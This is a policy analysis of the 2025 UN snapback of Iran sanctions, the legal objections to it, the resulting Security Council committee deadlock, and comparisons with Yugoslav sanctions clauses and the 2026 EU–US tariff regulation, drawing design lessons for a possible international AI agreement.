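On 8 September, South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency that month, tabled a draft to continue sanctions relief. It put off the vote while talks went on. On 9 September, in Cairo, Iran agreed with the IAEA on a way to restart inspections. Iran would report on its highly enriched uranium, and negotiations on a new inspection system would follow. The agreement set no dates, and nobody could have checked before the thirty days ended whether Iran was carrying it out. According to Security Council Report, this apparently left the E3 unsatisfied.

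When the Council voted on 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported continued relief, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. Russia had said that it was taking part only to vote for relief and did not accept that the notice was valid.

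Talks continued for another week at the UN General Assembly. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, suggested that he and the French had made progress on a framework for an extension but that France could not get American approval. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) notes that he gave no details, so it is hard to tell how close they came. The E3 complained that Iran had neither let inspectors back into its nuclear sites nor sent the IAEA a report on its stockpile. Iran may have been unable to reach the stockpile at the time, but it could still have reported what it knew. Davenport thought the uranium enriched to 60 per cent was probably in an underground facility at Esfahan, where the June strikes had blocked the entrance.

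On 26 September the Council rejected the Russian and Chinese draft for a six-month delay, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. Each member voted as it had in the earlier vote. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September (midnight GMT).

This time the UN Secretariat notified all member states and put the committee's website and blacklists back online, according to the E3's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025). In a briefing published by the United Nations, a UN official later told the Council that the sanctions "were re-applied on 27 September 2025". Russia and China still treat them as void.

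Iran argued that the two votes showed a lack of consensus about the notice, just as in 2020, and that the notice therefore had no effect. The comparison is awkward for the E3, because the objections of China and Russia would have stopped the process if South Korea had applied Djani's test, and there is no sign that the E3 complained about the test when it stopped the United States. The better answer to Iran is that the test was wrong, because requiring consensus on every notice would let any member block one, which the clause existed to prevent. Djani's result in 2020 was defensible because the United States was no longer a participant, but the reason he gave, a lack of consensus, would also have defeated a valid notice.

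The votes do not settle the matter either, because members were voting on whether to continue sanctions relief, and a state could oppose relief while doubting the notice. Denmark expressly backed the snapback, whereas Slovenia explained its vote as a call for a "reset".

### Whether the E3 had completed the dispute stages

In *Letter dated 19 August 2025*, China's ambassador, Fu (2025), said that the deal's own dispute process had to be completed before any notice could be given, as Polyanskiy had said for Russia. Britain told the Council in September that Resolution 2231 required only a notification from a participant.

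The text of paragraph 11 favours Britain because it does not mention the earlier stages, and paragraph 10 only encourages states to use them. Pickering and Luers had anticipated this argument in 2020, when the United States was accused of skipping the process. They read paragraph 10 as assuming that states must go through the earlier stages and encouraging them to *resolve* their disputes there. This reading fits paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, on what a notice should describe. But it is a weak basis for a strict condition, and the E3's notice did describe their efforts to use the process.

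The factual dispute is easier to judge. Russia's foreign ministry maintained, in a statement that Polyanskiy sent to the UN (*Letter dated 29 August 2025*, 2025), that the Joint Commission had never met to consider the E3's complaint of January 2020. Sedehi also writes that the Commission was never convened. But according to the notice that Beutin and colleagues sent, it met on 26 February 2020 to follow up on the coordinator's statement extending the process. Its chair recorded "serious concerns" about Iran's nuclear commitments. The Commission met again that September and December, and ministers met on 21 December. The Advisory Board never met, but it had to consider a complaint only if one of the two sides asked.

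A stronger objection is that the notice came more than five years after the complaint. Nobody had formally ended the extension agreed in early 2020. By 2025, Iran also had more than 20 times the 372 kilograms of enriched uranium that the IAEA reported in November 2019, two months before the complaint. A strict reader could ask whether a complaint about the smaller breach covered the larger one. But requiring a new complaint would have rewarded Iran for making the breach worse.

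Russia claimed more broadly that the process could not start until the participants agreed on how to fill the gaps in paragraph 36. If that were right, the accused state could block any complaint by withholding its agreement, and the snapback would have been useless from the start.

Both sides applied a stricter test to the other's complaints than to their own. The E3 dated Iran's first use of the process to July 2020 and dismissed any earlier attempt because the other participants had never recognised it. Iran says it started the process on 10 May 2018, two days after the American withdrawal. The Joint Commission met at Iran's request on 25 May, and ministers met on 6 July to review "unresolved issues". In the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Araghchi accused the EU's coordinator of omitting this from her account. He also pointed out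 that if a complaint needs the other side's recognition, the E3's complaint fails too, because Iran, Russia and China had rejected it.

The point is fair, but it also applies to Russia. Polyanskiy dismissed the E3's complaint because the Joint Commission had never decided to activate the process, yet in the same note he said Iran had exhausted it. If activation needed a decision by the Commission, Iran had not exhausted the process either. The E3 had also reversed their position. In 2020 they faulted Iran for skipping a procedure that Britain treated as optional in 2025.

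### Whether a party in breach could use the clause

The next objection relied on a 1971 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice. South Africa had governed Namibia under an international mandate and refused to leave after the UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966. The Court said that a party which "disowns or does not fulfil its own obligations" cannot keep the rights it claims to derive from the relationship. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, cited this principle against the United States in 2020, according to Radio Farda. In 2025 Russia, China and Iran cited it against the E3. They accused the E3 of going along with American sanctions, keeping their own sanctions after October 2023 and adding new ones.

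The Namibia opinion supports them less than the quotation suggests. The General Assembly had already found South Africa in breach and ended its mandate, and the Court upheld that decision. No comparable body had found the E3 in breach or taken away their right to notify the Council. Sedehi adds that the Court has repeatedly refused to dismiss claims at a preliminary stage on the ground that the claimant had "unclean hands", though it has left open whether the argument could matter later in a case. He thinks Iran and its allies would do better to rely on reciprocity and good faith.

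In 2020, Craft argued instead that the JCPOA was a political arrangement, so the United States had not broken a legal obligation when it stopped performing it. Russia and China held that the Council had made the JCPOA binding by endorsing it and attaching it to the resolution. Craft replied that the Council uses the word "decides" when it means to bind states, and that it had only endorsed the deal. She was probably right about how the Council drafts. But the whole snapback depends on Iran's failure to keep its promises in the JCPOA, so it is hard to see why the United States' failure to keep its own should be irrelevant, even if those promises were not binding.

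The E3 could have used Craft's argument, but they instead claimed to have kept their commitments throughout. That claim is hard to accept because they withheld the sanctions relief due in October 2023, even if they had an excuse.

The principle could also be used against Iran. Craft observed that states citing it against the United States were content for Iran to keep the benefits of Resolution 2231 while violating its limits on arms transfers. By 2025 Iran had also exceeded most of the deal's nuclear limits. If every party in breach lost its rights, the E3 would lose the snapback and Iran would lose its claim to sanctions relief. The Council could not determine from the principle alone which loss came first.

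The case against the United States in 2020 was stronger than the case against the E3 in 2025. Russia and China argued that the United States had both left the deal and violated it, whereas nobody could argue that the E3 had announced a withdrawal. The E3's own objection in 2020 relied only on the American departure, so they never accepted that a breach alone removed a state's right to use the clause. In *Letter from Seyed Abbas Araghchi Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Araghchi (2025) argued that the E3 had lost their standing through their conduct, and he tried to narrow the difference between the two cases by stressing that the deal had "participants" rather than "parties". But if conduct like the E3's ended a state's participation, Iran would have stopped being a participant too.

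### Whether Iran's breaches were a lawful response

Iran did not deny that it had stopped observing the limits. It argued that the deal allowed this after the United States reimposed its sanctions, and that the E3 could not treat a permitted remedy as a breach. Araghchi called the E3's complaint a "remedy against remedy". He pointed out that the E3 had faulted Iran for waiting to complain until after it had begun reducing its compliance. He argued that by doing so they had conceded that the order of events mattered, and that the United States had breached the deal first.

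This is Iran's best argument on fairness. China put it more simply in August 2025, writing that a snapback which ignored the American breach would amount to one-sided punishment. The E3 responded mainly on scale, arguing that uranium enriched to 60 per cent had no credible civilian use and that no other country without nuclear weapons was producing it. But Iran's statement in paragraph 26 covered stopping "in whole or in part" and did not require a proportionate response. The scale of the stockpile explains why the E3 were alarmed, but it does not show that Iran had exceeded a right to stop observing the limits.

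None of this affected the trigger, which depended on what the notifying state believed. A state could honestly believe there was significant non-performance even if Iran had a good defence. Iran put its case to the Council's members, but relief needed nine votes and no veto. France, Britain and the United States all voted against relief, so Iran would have lost even if it had persuaded every other member.

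A test based on belief could just as easily have protected the United States from a two-way clause. If belief had been enough to excuse a breach as well as to allege one, Trump would have met the test, because he believed the deal was bad for American security.

### Whether everything lapsed on 18 October 2025

On the day the resolution was due to expire, the envoys of China, Iran and Russia declared in *Letter dated 18 October 2025* (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025) that all the resolution's provisions had ended and that the Council had finished considering the Iranian nuclear issue. They relied on the ten-year limit in paragraph 8. The E3 replied in November that the snapback had already cancelled that limit, as paragraph 12 provides.

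The E3's reply is correct if their notice was valid. If the notice was invalid, paragraph 8 took effect as planned and Russia, China and Iran are right. The expiry argument therefore adds nothing to the other objections. It matters in practice because it made the dispute permanent. Before 18 October, the E3 could have answered a procedural complaint by completing the missing stage and sending a second notice. After that date, on the Russian view, no resolution remained under which to send one.

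The E3 had left themselves only a little room to correct a mistake. A second notice would have had to reach the Council by mid-September to take effect in time. That was less than three weeks after the first notice, and the dispute stages alone could take 35 days. If the E3 had sent the first notice in the spring, they could have repeated the whole process, but they would have given up months of negotiation.

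### What better drafting could have settled

The American claim of 2020 would have been the easiest to prevent. Craft herself observed that the drafters could have written "currently" participating. They could also have specified that a state would lose its right to send a notice as soon as it announced that it was leaving the deal.

The argument over the dispute stages was nearly as avoidable. The drafters could have stated whether those stages were a condition of a valid notice, when each stage began, and that a stage was complete once its time limit passed. They could have capped extensions, so that a process designed to take about a month could not stay open for years. They could also have let a state correct a defective notice after the expiry date if it had sent the original before then. These terms would have left the E3 and Russia with little to dispute about procedure.

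Objections about earlier breaches are harder to prevent through drafting. The resolution could have said that a state may send a notice even if it is in breach itself, which would have ruled out the Namibia argument. But Iran had little reason to accept that in 2015, because it would have allowed the other side to break its promises and then punish Iran for responding. The opposite rule, barring any state in breach, would have required someone to decide, once a dispute arose, whether the E3 had an excuse for October 2023 and whether Iran's reductions were lawful. A treaty can assign those decisions to a court or an arbitrator, but waiting for a ruling would make the snapback slower and less automatic.

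The drafters could also have named an official to certify that a notice was valid, so that the outcome did not depend on who held the Security Council presidency that month. In 2025 this might have produced the same result with less doubt about its legality, but it would not have made Russia and China accept it. Both had voted for the clause in 2015 and helped to enforce its limits against the United States in 2020, yet in 2025 they refused to recognise sanctions that the UN Secretariat treated as restored.

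## What the 2025 snapback restored and what stayed blocked

On 28 September 2025, the snapback led the UN to reissue its list of people and companies subject to an asset freeze, and the EU quickly issued regulations to apply the sanctions in its member states (Iran Watch, 2025). The restored sanctions also included an arms embargo and a ban on trade in missile technology.

The old resolutions had relied on the 1737 Committee to run the sanctions and on a panel of experts to look for violations. The snapback restored the legal basis for both, but the Council's members still had to agree on who would do the work.

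| Function | What it needed after the snapback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The six resolutions | Nothing | In force, though Russia, China and Iran deny it |
| The sanctions list and committee website | Work by UN staff | Back online |
| Exemptions from the asset freeze | No objection in the committee | Nine went through by March 2026 |
| Updates to the list | Consensus in the committee | Blocked in April 2026 |
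| The committee's 90-day reports | Consensus in the committee | Blocked |
| A committee chair | Agreement of all fifteen Council members | None by late August 2026 |
| Council meetings on the subject | Nine votes, with no veto available | Held in March, June and July 2026 |
| Members for the expert panel | Consensus | None appointed |
| Renewal of the panel's mandate | Nine votes, with a veto available | Vetoed in September 2026 |

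### What worked without a new agreement

UN sanctions operate through national law. Britain and the EU already had part of that law in place, because they had kept the measures they were due to lift in October 2023. The restored arms embargo could have made more difference in Russia and China, since the UN had stopped prohibiting most arms sales to Iran in 2020, but neither country considers itself bound by the sanctions.

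The committee still processed exemptions from the asset freeze. According to a draft committee report described in Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee held no meetings between 27 September 2025 and 10 March 2026, but it received nine exemption requests and objected to none. Russia and China apparently responded to each request by repeating that they did not recognise the committee. They had little reason to object, since an objection would have kept the assets frozen in countries that apply the sanctions.

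Updating the list was harder. In April 2026 Russia and China apparently opposed an American request to update some entries, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Companies change their names or trade through new companies, so a sanctions list that nobody can update will gradually stop covering its targets.

### Why the committee had no chair

Elected members usually chair the Council's sanctions committees. The ten elected members for the coming year agree on a list of chairs, which the five permanent members must then approve. Security Council Report's *A Second Year of Delays in the Allocation of Subsidiary Body Chairs* (2026) explains that members treat this list as a package, so a dispute over one committee delays the appointment of chairs for all the others.

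The first obstacle in 2026 was unrelated to Iran. The United States apparently opposed Colombia's bid to chair the Haiti sanctions committee, and Colombia gave up the bid in December 2025. The members then split over whether the package should include the 1737 Committee. France, Britain and the United States insisted that it should, and Russia and China refused.

Colombia tried to broker a compromise, starting in late March. It proposed to separate the 1737 Committee from the package in four steps:

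1. Diplomats from all fifteen members would agree verbally on who would chair the committee.
2. Two coordinators, one for the elected members and one for the permanent members, would pass this on to UN staff, again verbally.
3. The committee would meet and appoint its own chair, as a 1998 Council note allows.
4. The Council's president would publish a list of all the other chairs, without mentioning the 1737 Committee.

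Most members agreed, including the three Western powers, who had strongly opposed separating the committee from the rest. Russia and China would not have had to approve any document naming the committee, but they were apparently uncomfortable with letting it meet, probably because a meeting would itself have been evidence that it existed. The elected members forced a closed discussion on 21 May, which made no progress.

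In the meantime, each month's Council president stood in for the missing chairs. The written rule, quoted in *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, provides for this only in January, but members informally extended it. The presidents did only the urgent work. Some members apparently thought that running the committees normally would reduce the pressure to reach a deal. A president could also decline a task. China, which held the presidency in May, chose not to circulate the 1737 Committee's report, so Colombia circulated it in June.

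The dispute also disrupted work unrelated to Iran. Other sanctions committees could not hear from their experts between reports. The Council's working group on children and armed conflict had seven country reports waiting, and it was already behind because of a shorter delay in 2025. By July the Council had gone longer without agreed chairs than at any time since it began recording them in 1979.

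In August the ten elected members and the five due to join in 2027 complained publicly. Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group believed that Russia, with China's implicit support, was retaliating for the return of the sanctions (quoted in Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*). Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, blamed Western members for refusing to reconsider outdated sanctions. If Forti is right, a state that cannot stop an automatic clause may obstruct other business that needs its consent. An AI agreement would be exposed to the same tactic if one body handled both the snapback and the agreement's other business.

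### Why eleven votes were enough in July but not in September

Russia and China could not stop the Council from discussing the sanctions. A vote on the agenda is procedural, so it needs only nine votes and no member can veto it. When the Council met in December 2025, the two countries objected but did not ask for a vote. On 12 March 2026 Russia demanded one. Eleven members voted to hold the meeting, Russia and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The Council split the same way on 9 June, as the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* records, and again on 10 July.

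These meetings achieved little. The March meeting was meant to be a briefing on the committee's report, but Russia and China had blocked the report. They had also held up the Council's programme for the month, which members adopted only after the meeting. In June the American representative complained that the two countries were still preventing the committee from reporting.

On 17 September the Council voted on an American draft to extend the expert panel's mandate for a year. The vote was again eleven to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts*, 2026). But this decision was substantive, so the Russian and Chinese votes were vetoes. The mandate was due to expire on 26 September (Brunnstrom, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, 2026). The committee has no fixed term, so it still formally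 exists.

The panel restored in 2025 never had any members. Secretary-General Guterres had proposed experts, but appointing them required consensus, and Russia and China rejected the candidates. Nichols (2026) notes in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the Council had therefore worked without a panel for the whole year. Extending the panel's mandate would probably have left it empty. The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts would have exposed prohibited dealings between Iran and its partners. Nebenzya replied that the draft resolution had no legal basis because the snapback was illegal.

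The sanctions had returned by default in 2025, but the panel would expire unless its supporters secured a new decision every year, which Russia and China could block.

### Monitoring without the Council's consent

In June, Liberia had suggested that the Council ask the secretary-general to arrange interim reporting by UN staff. This would have avoided the disputes over the chair and the experts, but Russia or China could probably have vetoed the request.

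After the September veto, France said it would study how to ensure states enforce the sanctions. The Associated Press pointed to North Korea as a possible model. Russia vetoed the UN's monitoring of the North Korean sanctions in March 2024, and a group of states then set up their own monitoring team. A team for Iran could include the E3 and the United States. Massoud reported that by 1 October the United States was pushing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions.

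Such a team could gather evidence without Russian or Chinese consent. But if only governments that support the sanctions took part, other states could dismiss its findings more easily than those of a UN panel. The team also could not appoint a committee chair or update the UN list. Britain told the General Assembly that the sanctions remain binding on every state without the panel, but that the panel's loss will make the committee's work harder, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026).

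### What happened after the sanctions returned

The effects of the snapback are hard to separate from those of war. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, three months before the sanctions returned, and again on 28 February 2026, five months after. Those five months are the best period for studying the clause's own effects, but there is little independent evidence from them.

Iran's most direct response to the return of sanctions was to say it would suspend cooperation with the IAEA, though Davenport found the details unclear. This cast doubt on the agreement the two had reached in Cairo weeks earlier. Inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile since the June strikes, so the verification problem predated the snapback.

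The war then made inspection much harder. DiCarlo (2026), the UN's under-secretary-general for political affairs, reported in *Remarks to the Security Council on Non-Proliferation* that the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning an unbroken record of material and equipment, at all of Iran's declared nuclear facilities. She said the agency's awareness had deteriorated significantly after the attacks that began in February. The agency did not think it could recover the missing knowledge, including about centrifuges and heavy water. Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* that the agency's board voted on 9 September to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance. The Council's permanent members could not agree on whether the Iranian nuclear issue was still on the Council's agenda.

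The evidence on arms deals is mainly American accusations. According to a Voice of America editorial, American ambassador Bruce accused Russia of repeatedly acquiring short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. If Russia did supply the helicopters, the restored embargo did not stop that sale, though it may have deterred other sellers or reduced what Russia was willing to supply. Without a working expert panel to investigate such claims, outsiders have to choose between the American account and Russia's position that there is no embargo to violate.

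The effect on trade is even harder to measure. In another Voice of America editorial, the American ambassador Mike Waltz described the UN measures as "narrowly-scoped" to Iran's nuclear, missile and conventional arms programmes and its support for terrorism. Much of the wider economic pressure came from the United States' own sanctions and, during the war, from its naval blockade. In September 2026 Iran offered to reopen the Strait of Hormuz in return for an end to the blockade, the lifting of sanctions on its oil and the release of frozen assets, according to Al-Monitor's *Washington denounces Iran's truce proposal as 'cynical'* (2026). The UN resolutions had not imposed the blockade or banned purchases of Iranian oil, so Iran seems to have cared most about pressure that the UN snapback had not created.

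In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding to end the war. DiCarlo and Security Council Report date it to 17 June, but Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026), published on 16 June, gives 14 June, which may be the date of an announcement or a preliminary signing. The memorandum opened sixty days of talks. DiCarlo said it provided for diluting Iran's enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision and for discussing future enrichment. Security Council Report saw only "a glimmer of hope" in the memorandum because it left agreement on nuclear matters to a final deal.

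According to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, France told the Council on 10 July that Iran had already violated the memorandum by attacking ships in the strait. By mid-September the war was at a stalemate.

The restored sanctions gave Western states something to offer in these talks. France said only a robust nuclear agreement would make it possible to lift them. But Iran was also under attack and blockade, so nobody can say how much the prospect of UN relief influenced Iran. It would also be awkward for the Council to lift sanctions that two of its permanent members believe ended in 2025.

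### What a clause must fund and staff in advance

A future snapback would need monitors who are already in place when someone triggers it. The parties could appoint them when they sign the agreement, before anyone knows whose conduct they will investigate, and choose replacements in advance. The monitors' mandate should last as long as the restrictions do. If the parties want to review the mandate every year, it should continue by default.

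The chair could also be chosen automatically. Security Council Report suggests several ways to avoid vacancies on the Council's committees. Continuing members could keep their posts, a vice-chair could step in, or the Council could assign the posts by alphabetical order, regional rotation or lot. Which method is used matters less than whether it works without further agreement. Monitors should also be able to publish their reports without the approval of the states they report on.

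Keeping the list of restricted parties up to date is harder. A proposed change could take effect unless a majority objects, so that one or two states could not block it. But this would also make it easier to add a party wrongly, so the clause would need a quick way to appeal. The nine exemptions show that a committee can process routine requests during a serious political dispute if silence counts as consent.

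Funding should also be committed in advance. The leading AI states would probably pay most of the costs of an AI agreement. If they paid annually, they could weaken the body that monitors their own developers by withholding a contribution. They could instead pay several years' costs into a fund before the excluded states accept any limits.

Hiring monitors in advance would not guarantee them access. The IAEA had inspectors and a legal right to inspect, but it still lost track of Iran's nuclear material. If monitors first asked to enter a leading developer's data centres after a missed access deadline, they would be asking when the developer had the most reason to refuse. Regular inspections would have to begin well before the deadline so that a refusal would be noticed early.

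## Automatic reimposition in the Yugoslav sanctions and the EU–US tariff deal

In the Iranian case, the E3 could trigger the return of sanctions and were also parties to the dispute. Two decades earlier, the Security Council had written clauses that gave this power to outsiders. The clauses applied to the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro and had been under UN sanctions since 1992 for its part in the war in Bosnia. In 1994 its government decided to close the border with Bosnia, which would cut off supplies to the Bosnian Serbs, and the Council offered some sanctions relief in return.

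### Triggers held by outsiders

Resolution 943 of September 1994 suspended sanctions on sport, cultural exchanges and a passenger ferry to Italy, among other things, for an initial 100 days. According to the United Nations summary, the 100 days would begin only after the secretary-general certified that Yugoslavia was effectively closing the border.

A report from the secretary-general could also end the relief. The UN Security Council (1994) asked him to report immediately if he had evidence that the closure was failing. The suspension would then end on the fifth working day after his report, "unless the Security Council decides to the contrary". Any permanent member could therefore have brought the sanctions back by vetoing a decision to keep them suspended. The Iran deal used the same reversed vote 21 years later.

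An international peace conference had a mission in Yugoslavia, so he did not have to rely on accounts from Yugoslavia or its enemies. He passed the mission's reports to the Council. The UN Security Council (1995) had one of them before it that September, along with a draft resolution.

The Council went much further on 22 November 1995, the day after the parties initialled a peace agreement at Dayton, Ohio, when it indefinitely suspended a long list of sanctions on Yugoslavia in Resolution 1022. Fourteen members voted in favour and Russia abstained, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 1022 (1995)* (1995).

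The UN Security Council's *Former Yugoslavia, U.N. Doc. S/RES/1022 (1995)* (1995) contains two snapbacks. Under one, the sanctions would return from the fifth day if the secretary-general reported that Yugoslavia had failed to formally sign the agreement on the appointed day and that the other parties were ready to sign. This provision did not mention a Council decision to stop the sanctions from returning, presumably because there is little to discuss about whether a government has signed. Yugoslavia signed in Paris that December.

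The other snapback covered the period after the signing. Either the civilian official who oversaw the peace agreement (the High Representative) or the commander of the international force in Bosnia could trigger it by telling the Council that Yugoslavia or the Bosnian Serb authorities were "failing significantly to meet their obligations". The suspension would then end on the fifth day unless the Council decided otherwise. The Council was to consider the nature of the failure, so it could excuse a minor one.

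Naming an office to trigger reimposition avoids the argument over standing that the United States lost in 2020. Nobody could have claimed that the High Representative had withdrawn from the peace agreement or had broken it first. An outsider may also know more than a rival, as a commander with troops on the ground probably would.

These outsiders were not entirely neutral, though. NATO, which led the international force, had bombed Bosnian Serb positions a few months earlier. The commander's report also had to pass through "the appropriate political authorities", which probably gave the governments behind the force a chance to delay it. An official may also be less willing to act than a rival would be. The High Representative needed the cooperation of the people he might have to report, and Resolution 1022 did not require him to report them. Excluded states might still prefer this kind of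 trigger to one that relies on their own complaints, which they would probably be reluctant to make.

No sanctions appear to have been reimposed under either resolution. The Council had promised to end the sanctions ten days after Bosnia's first free elections, provided that Bosnian Serb forces stayed out of agreed zones, and it ended them in Resolution 1074 of October 1996. The clauses' effect is hard to judge. The threat of automatic sanctions may have kept Yugoslavia compliant, but the officials may also have tolerated breaches because reimposing full sanctions on five days' notice seemed too severe.

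### Why a suspended measure returns more easily

A suspended measure is still law, so it applies again once the suspension ends, and no one has to readopt it. A terminated measure no longer exists, so someone has to adopt it again unless the drafters provided in advance for cancelling the termination, as they did in Resolution 2231.

Suspending a measure can also keep the body that administers it in place. Resolution 1022 kept the Yugoslav sanctions committee and asked it to adapt its guidelines. If the High Representative had reported a failure, the committee could have resumed its earlier work within the week. The 1737 Committee, by contrast, had to be revived after years out of existence, which gave Russia and China an opportunity to leave it without a chair.

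Once the Council terminated the sanctions on Yugoslavia, they would no longer return automatically. In Resolution 1074, the Council said only that it would consider new measures if a party seriously failed to meet its obligations. As with the petroleum threat against North Korea, nothing would take effect unless the Council acted again. When it wanted an arms embargo on Yugoslavia in March 1998, because of the violence in Kosovo, it had to adopt a new resolution.

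The length of a suspension matters as well. Under Resolution 943, the sanctions would return after 100 days if the Council did nothing, even without an adverse report. Under Resolution 1022, the suspension was indefinite, so doing nothing preserved the relief. A fixed period protects better against officials who fail to report a breach, but it is less fair to the restricted party. A permanent member could have ended the relief by vetoing its renewal even if Yugoslavia had done everything asked of it.

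Some sanctions relief cannot be reversed. Resolution 1022 allowed states to release frozen Yugoslav assets, except those subject to legal claims. If the sanctions had returned, states could have frozen any assets still within their reach, but not money that had already left.

Suspension could also give a reversed snapback an earlier restriction to restore. When they sign, the leading AI states could accept limits on their developers and immediately suspend those limits. If they then missed the access deadline, the suspension would end. Because the limits would already exist, regulators could prepare to apply them. But the leading AI states would still have to agree to the limits.

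### The EU's safeguards against an American breach

The Yugoslav clauses threatened a small country already under sanctions. The EU has recently written conditions aimed at the United States, with which it did more than €1.6 trillion of trade in 2024.

In July 2025 the United States and the EU made a deal at President Trump's Turnberry golf resort in Scotland. The United States would cap its tariffs on most EU goods at 15 per cent. The EU would remove its duties on American industrial goods and give better access to some American food. Steel and aluminium stayed outside the cap, at 50 per cent. That August the US Department of Commerce extended the 50 per cent tariff to the metal content of 407 more categories of "derivative" products, meaning goods made with steel or aluminium.

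The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1455* (2026) sets out the EU's side of the deal and has applied since 1 July 2026. Four of its provisions could end some or all of the tariff cuts.

| Provision | What sets it off | If nobody decides anything |
|---|---|---|
| General suspension | The United States fails to carry out the deal, undermines it or seems likely to, or circumstances change | The cuts continue |
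| Steel and aluminium suspension | The American tariff on derivatives is still above 15 per cent on 31 December 2026 | The cuts continue |
| Import safeguard | The cuts increase imports enough to cause or threaten serious injury to EU industry | The cuts continue |
| Expiry | The date, 31 December 2029 | The cuts end |

Only the expiry of the tariff cuts is automatic, and it does not depend on what the United States does. Renewing the cuts would take new legislation. The import safeguard protects European producers from a surge in imports, and it does not depend on an American breach either.

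The grounds for the general suspension are very broad. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can act before a breach has happened if there is "sufficient indication" that one will. But under the regulation the Commission is only "empowered" to suspend the tariff cuts, not required to. It must first examine the evidence and then submit its decision to a committee of officials from the member states, who can block it. Governments that feared American retaliation against their exporters could vote against it.

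The European Parliament cannot trigger a suspension itself. In its *Follow up to the European Parliament legislative resolution* (2026), the European Commission promised to take "utmost account" of Parliament's views before proposing any suspension. Bernd Lange, who chairs Parliament's trade committee and steered the regulation through it, argued in *Neue US-Zölle*, a statement of 25 November 2026, that the Commission must use the clause if the United States breaks the deal. Parliament may have wanted that, but it is hard to find such a duty in the word "empowered".

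The steel provision has a more precise test. Like an access deadline, it names a figure and a date. Its weakness is that it tests compliance on only one day. If the United States cut the tariff to 15 per cent for 31 December and raised it again in January, the provision would not be triggered. The Commission would then have to rely on the general suspension, where a breach would be harder to prove because the deal never capped these tariffs.

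The penalty is also small. The Commission could restore only the EU's ordinary duties on American iron, steel and aluminium, which are far below 50 per cent.

### How the safeguards changed under pressure

Lange had first proposed a tougher rule in his draft report of October 2025. The EU would not have lowered its duties on American steel and aluminium until the two sides had settled the 50 per cent tariff on European derivatives, according to Agence Europe's *EU cannot lower its tariffs on US steel and aluminium without concession*. As in Resolution 943, the relief would have started only after a condition was met.

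The final regulation reversed the order: the EU cut its duties on metals first, in July 2026, and let the Commission restore them if the problem remained at the end of the year. If the US does nothing, the cuts now stay in place unless the Commission decides otherwise. Eurometal's *EU institutions agree US deal, steel ‘derivatives’ relief* reports that the expiry date also moved, from March 2028 in the previous draft to the end of 2029.

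While the EU was settling these terms, Trump threatened it with "much higher" tariffs unless it removed its duties on American industrial goods by 4 July 2026, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU bows to Trump pressure on tariffs but warns of future chaos* (2026). Parliament approved the regulation on 16 June, and it took effect three days before his deadline.

The threat probably explains the timing better than the individual concessions. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached their compromise in May after five hours of talks. BusinessWorld's *EU prepares to cut US import duties to avert Trump’s tariff increases* (2026) reported that it included stronger provisions for suspension in case Trump reneged. The European Parliament's *Agreement reached to put EU-US trade on a more stable footing* also presents the compromise as stricter than the Commission's original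 proposal. The safeguards were therefore weaker than in Lange's draft but stronger than in the Commission's proposal. Lange defended the expiry date by calling the deal "unbalanced, unfair" and arguing that such a law should not last forever, according to Supply Chain Dive.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission had apparently not suspended any of the cuts by the start of December 2026, although it had already had one likely occasion to do so. In February the US Supreme Court struck down much of Trump's tariff programme, and he replaced it with a temporary surcharge that was due to lapse in July. The regulation's example of a breach is a failure to deal with the EU's concerns about the 15 per cent cap when the surcharge lapsed. On 22 July, Euronews' *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses* (2026) reported that the EU was about to accept new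 American tariffs. As Lange pointed out, whether these were a breach depended on the total tariff on each European product.

In late November the United States was preparing another set of tariffs, this time over alleged industrial overcapacity in the EU and 13 other trading partners. Lange said the tariffs would reportedly respect the 15 per cent cap and might take effect in January 2027. The Greek journalist Gaveas (2026) reports in *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* that the Commission insisted on the cap and reserved the right to suspend the EU's concessions.

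The steel test will be harder to avoid. In May, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) described the American tariffs on derivatives as significantly above the 15 per cent threshold. On 1 December, Euronews' *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026) put American duties on steel and aluminium at up to 50 per cent and treated EU retaliation as an open question. If the tariff on derivatives is still above the threshold on 31 December, the Commission will have the power to act and will have to decide whether to use it.

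### Countermeasures that return by default

On 24 July 2025, three days before the Turnberry deal, the EU also adopted separate countermeasures on €93 billion of American imports. After the deal, it suspended them for six months. A second suspension ran from 7 February to 6 August 2026, according to the European Outdoor Group. If the Commission had let either suspension run out, the duties would have applied automatically the next day.

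It renewed the suspension both times. The European Commission (2026) announced the second renewal at the end of July as a "seamless continuation". In the regulation that carried it out, the European Commission (2026) promised to keep the suspension under continuous review and reserved the right to take further action.

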